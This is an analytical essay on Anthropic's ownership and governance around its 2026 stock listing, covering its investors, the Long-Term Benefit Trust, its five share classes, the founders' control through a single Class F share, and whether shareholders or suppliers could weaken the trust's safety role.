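OpenAI's foundation still appoints the company's directors, although it owns only about a quarter of the shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separated votes from money even further. When it listed on the stock market in November 2026, its seven founders owned roughly a tenth of the company but controlled a majority of the general shareholder vote. A trust with no financial stake could elect most of the board.

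### From a patron to the cloud companies

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 after disagreements over its direction and its approach to safety. They included Dario Amodei, who had run research there, and his sister Daniela. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, so funders could judge them by that result as well as their CVs. The founders set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in 2021.

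| Investor | Sum | Votes | Main reason for investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn and others, May 2021 | $124 million | Terms not public | Concern about the risks of AI |
| FTX, April 2022 | $500 million | None | Belief in AI and interest in its safety |
| Google, from early 2023 | About $300 million, then up to $2 billion more | None | A large cloud customer |
| Amazon, from September 2023 | $8 billion agreed by November 2024 | None | A cloud customer that would use its chips |

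Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, had long funded research on the dangers of AI and was an early investor in DeepMind. He was close to being a patron, though he bought shares and could make a great deal from them.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, supplied most of a $580 million round. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to AI safety and other causes. Amodei later said he had seen enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

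That precaution mattered within months, when FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its stake passed to bankruptcy administrators who had to repay its customers. In 2024 they sold the shares in two main batches for $884 million and $452 million, together about 2.7 times what FTX had paid. An Abu Dhabi state fund was the largest buyer in the first batch. If the shares had carried votes, those votes would have gone first to the administrators and then to the highest bidders.

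Amazon and Google could accept shares without votes because they expected to gain in other ways. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's chips. Google also gained a large customer, as well as a stake in a competitor to OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. Giving up votes also made it less likely that competition authorities would treat the investments as mergers. Britain's authority examined both partnerships in 2024 and did not open a full investigation into either.

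Spark Capital, an ordinary venture investor, led a $450 million round in 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. By May 2026 Anthropic could raise $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, giving up only 6.7% of the company.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Non-voting shares protected the founders from investors but did not hold the founders to the mission. Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to do that. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a Delaware "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a stated purpose rather than for named people.

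The trust could initially elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. This schedule probably made investors more willing to accept the trust, because early investors joined when it elected only one director and later investors knew the terms before they invested.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. One of those four seats requires additional approval. The trust can also remove the directors it elects.

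The trust's right to four board seats does not guarantee it four votes, because a seat can be vacant. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three trust directors and three others. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have decided the vote if the two groups had disagreed.

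The trust has places for five trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four who held them in October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard

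None of the trustees is an AI researcher by profession. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher now on the board of OpenAI's foundation, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei. The founders helped choose the original trustees. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a law professor who said this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The fifth seat has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid quarrels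 with management. Barring trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave the trust would reduce that problem.

The trust can only choose directors and give advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. If management wanted to release one and the trustees objected, the trustees would have to either persuade their directors to intervene or replace those directors.

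### The listing and the five classes of share

In November, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share. The 980 million shares came to $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised before in an IPO. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of the $81.3 billion for shares they sold. The banks that handled the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares from the company, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed. Seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares privately. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so the public offering,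 including the banks' option, transferred only about 6% of the company.

Those buyers could choose which company to invest in but had no say in the terms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, sets out five share classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, one vote a share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
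| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Only what the law requires | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | General matters, 50.1% | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but if it sells them to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Such a sale would not weaken the founders' control, because all Class A shares together are capped at 49.9% of the general vote.

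### How seven people keep 50.1%

In September, *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* (Dina, 2026) put each founder's stake at about 2%, or about 14% for all seven. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave them with about 2.8% combined.

The filing implies smaller stakes. According to Lichtenberg, it lists about 240 million Class A shares for each founder, and a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4%, and the seven together own 9.9%, or 2% after the gifts. Under either set of figures, the single Class F share gives them 50.1% of the general vote.

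Under the more usual arrangement, in which founders' shares carry ten votes each, the founders would lose their majority after giving away this much stock. If they own 14% of the company and all other shares carry one vote, they have 140/(140 + 86) = 62% of the vote. If giving reduces their stake to 2.8%, they have 28/(28 + 97.2) = 22%. They lose their majority once their stake falls below one-eleventh, or 9.1%.

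Anthropic's founders can also vote their own Class A shares. If these made up 15% of that class, they would add about 7.5 percentage points to the 50.1%. Founders can sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares.

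The founders' Class F share lets them decide most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors, the Amodeis, and holders of preferred stock elected one, so the founders have gained control of the seat that belonged to investors. The share does not let them elect or remove the trust's four directors, and it gives them no money if someone buys the company.

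The Founder LLC holds the Class F share, and a majority of the founders in the LLC decides how to vote it. If they cannot agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders decide the outcome. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one takes no part. If 70% of the Class A votes are in favor, 70% of the Class F votes count in favor, and the proposal passes with 70% overall.

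Founders lose their place in the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that they could give away 98% of their shares and stay. That would leave the seven with about 0.2% of Anthropic. The Class F share lapses if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days, though Ya Libnan's account also counts founders' successors toward the three. If only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

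After the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Only about a third of the directors will then come up for election each year, which slows any takeover. The trust's share has no expiry date, so its power over the board should outlast the founders'.

### Who can overrule the trust

Soon after Anthropic announced the trust, critics asked whether shareholders could abolish it. Anthropic had acknowledged that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not published the thresholds. Amazon and Google owned so much of the company that the critics thought a few investors might be able to reach those thresholds.

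The charter gave the trust some protection. An early version required at least 75% of the directors to approve changes to the trust's powers, which meant four votes on a board of five, so three trust directors could have blocked a change. By October 2026, according to loops, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. loops concluded that any override had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was still secret. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, also described the terms as undisclosed. Anthropic published the agreement with its filing four days later.

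The critics were right that others could override the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Amazon and Google are no longer the main danger, because their Class N shares have no general vote.

Outside investors would struggle to pass a change alone because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. If a change required two-thirds of that vote, for example, outside investors would fall short even if they held every Class A share and all agreed. The founders would need about a third of the Class A votes in addition to their own. Outside investors would also fall short at any other threshold of half or more.

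Some scholars consider an override useful. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School wrote before the founders' share became public. They thought a supermajority of investors could end the trust, and Fried argued that this "kill switch" would stop trustees from going too far.

Their warning example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could defend the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, against the directors' wishes. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business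 from the rest of the company.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians who cannot be removed may harm both investors and the guardians' own cause. At Anthropic, however, the people best placed to remove the guardians now include the founders, whom the guardians are supposed to check. Investors would probably remove them if the trust was destroying the company's value. The founders might do so for the same reason, or because the trust was checking them as intended.

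### Protection of a mission or entrenchment of seven people

In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It argues that shareholders who could replace the directors would eventually put profit ahead of safety. The structure removes most of that pressure. It also spreads the founders' power among seven people, who have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and lets the trust choose most directors.

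The pledge weakens the founders' financial motives. A founder with 1.4% of a $1.5 trillion company owns about $21 billion of stock. If a risky release would raise the company's value by 10%, the founder gains $2.1 billion before the promised gifts and $420 million after them. That is still a lot of money, and the pledge doesn't reduce their wish to win or to stay in charge.

Anthropic can point to some costly choices. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and it has not built image or video generators, which it says would have taken compute from research and safety. The Mythos Preview decision is the better evidence, because skipping image generation could also make sense for any company concentrating on its main product.

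The other reading is that the structure mainly entrenches the founders. Like the hypothetical founder with 60% of the votes, they have no obligation to use the Class F share for safety. Anthropic states in the filing that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Daniela Amodei chairs the board. She also sits on the committee that Nasdaq would usually require to consist of independent directors, because the trust's control exempts Anthropic from that rule.

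The protection against outside investors is about as strong as a listed company can offer. Protection against the founders depends on the trust, which is weakest when the founders and staff agree. Such agreement is realistic, since nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in November 2023. Employees who own stock would also have a financial reason to oppose a long delay. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the trust could therefore lose its powers just when it was the only body objecting.

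The trust would still matter in less extreme cases. If the founders disagreed among themselves, or most employees thought the trustees had a point, the trust's directors could stop a plan. Removing the trust would also take time and attract attention, which might discourage founders who had publicly promised to respect it.

### Did investors charge for the missing votes?

Investors knew that founder control might affect the price. In a scorecard published before the filing, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance but said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the share structure was known. This was the widest range on the scorecard. Anthropic warned that its structure could reduce the value of the Class A stock.

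Demand was nevertheless strong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that the company first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. It sold more shares than that, at $83, to buyers who could read all the terms. The missing votes did not stop these investors from buying, but they may have lowered the price. If the same investors would have paid $92 for shares in a company with equal votes, the $83 price already included a 10% discount.

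The price after the listing cannot settle this either. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50, reached $114.99 and fell to around $95 the same afternoon. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day. A 10% discount would be worth about $9 a share, less than half of the fall on the first afternoon. An early rise may mean only that the company sold its shares too cheaply, and a later rise may mean only that its business did well, so neither shows what equal votes would have been worth. Ritter's high returns for founder-controlled technology companies have the same limitation.

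The difference in price between Class A and Class N shares would be a poor measure of the value of a vote, even though the two have the same claim on profits. A Class A vote carries little influence while the founders hold 50.1%, and Class N shares usually gain votes when they are sold. A vote might be worth paying for if Anthropic had no Class F share.

Even a real discount would have caused little dilution. Anthropic sold 1.103 billion shares in the public offering for $91.6 billion. At $92.22 a share, it could have raised the same money by selling 993 million. The extra 110 million shares are about 0.6% of the company. The larger loss would fall on existing shareholders. The founders, who own a tenth of the company, would be about $17 billion poorer, and charities would bear most of that because the founders have pledged to give away 80%.

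### Suppliers who are also owners

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, before counting the banks' extra shares. Together they had a claim to 28% of the profits but no general vote. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought the shares in the $26 billion private sale. Zinner counts five of these seven buyers as suppliers of chips or computing to Anthropic.

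Google and AMD have rights under their contracts that their shares do not give them. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Google then paid $10 billion of its commitment early, and AMD paid $2.5 billion, by buying shares in the private sale. Anthropic received that $12.5 billion without having to meet the conditions, but the amount it could request later fell by the same amount.

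Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chips it rents to Anthropic. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash. If Anthropic left $1 billion of notes unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

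A revenue target can work against a safety commitment without anyone asking for a vote. Suppose Anthropic delayed a model, missed a target and lost $10 billion of funding. At a pre-money valuation of $1.5 trillion, it could replace the money by selling 0.7% of the company. If its value had fallen to $150 billion, it would have to sell 6.3%, perhaps to buyers who disliked the delay. The founders would keep their 50.1% either way, but in the second case they would have a much stronger reason to release the model.

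Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. The $117 billion from the listing would cover about 20 months at that rate. After that, Anthropic will depend on its customers, its existing cash and more outside funding, so it has less freedom to slow down than its voting structure suggests.

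Anthropic already uses chips from several companies, which gives it some protection that OpenAI lacked in 2023, when it could not easily leave Microsoft. This protection is weaker than the number of suppliers suggests, because Broadcom helps design Google's chips and TSMC makes the most advanced chips for nearly all of them. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic. But all of these suppliers gain when Anthropic buys more, and Google and Microsoft also compete with it, so none has much reason to support a long pause.

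### What a young venture could ask for

Most founders could not get a share like Class F in a first round. Anthropic's founders got it after building one of the world's most valuable companies, just before a listing that many investors wanted to join. Fortune (2025) cautions that founders have to keep earning unusually strong control terms, because later investors will ask for ordinary ones if results are mediocre.

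Shares with ten votes each are more realistic. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's guide to AI deals, describes them and founder-majority boards as typical of the founder protections that companies now negotiate. If the first owners start with all the stock and sell 20% in each round, ten votes a share keeps them above half the votes through ten rounds. Only founders who plan to give most of their stock away need something like Class F. Goodwin adds that the board rights can continue after a founder leaves the company. Anthropic's rule that founders who quit leave the LLC is stricter, and investors should find it easier to accept.

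A venture can also persuade strategic investors to accept non-voting shares if more than one cloud company is interested. Anthropic could offer to become a customer of each, which was worth more to them than a minority vote. A venture with only one possible supplier would have less success, and should probably use its bargaining power to secure the right to buy compute elsewhere.

A mission trust is easiest to set up at the beginning, when investors give up little by agreeing to its future seats and the founders are least sure what they will want later. The 2023 schedule, which started with one director in five, is a good model. Few founders have copied it. Fried and Reiter note that neither Sutskever nor Murati did so after leaving OpenAI, and Fried thinks needing another group's agreement can slow a company in a fast-moving field.

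A new trust could fix some of the weaknesses in Anthropic's. The charter could give the trustees 60 days to fill an empty board seat and deny the chief executive a tie-breaking vote until they do. It could require at least two trustees with technical knowledge of AI safety. Founders and employees could keep the power to abolish the trust, but only through two votes a year apart, with the trust's directors in office throughout. Investors would lose little from the delay, and the trustees would have time to explain their objections publicly.
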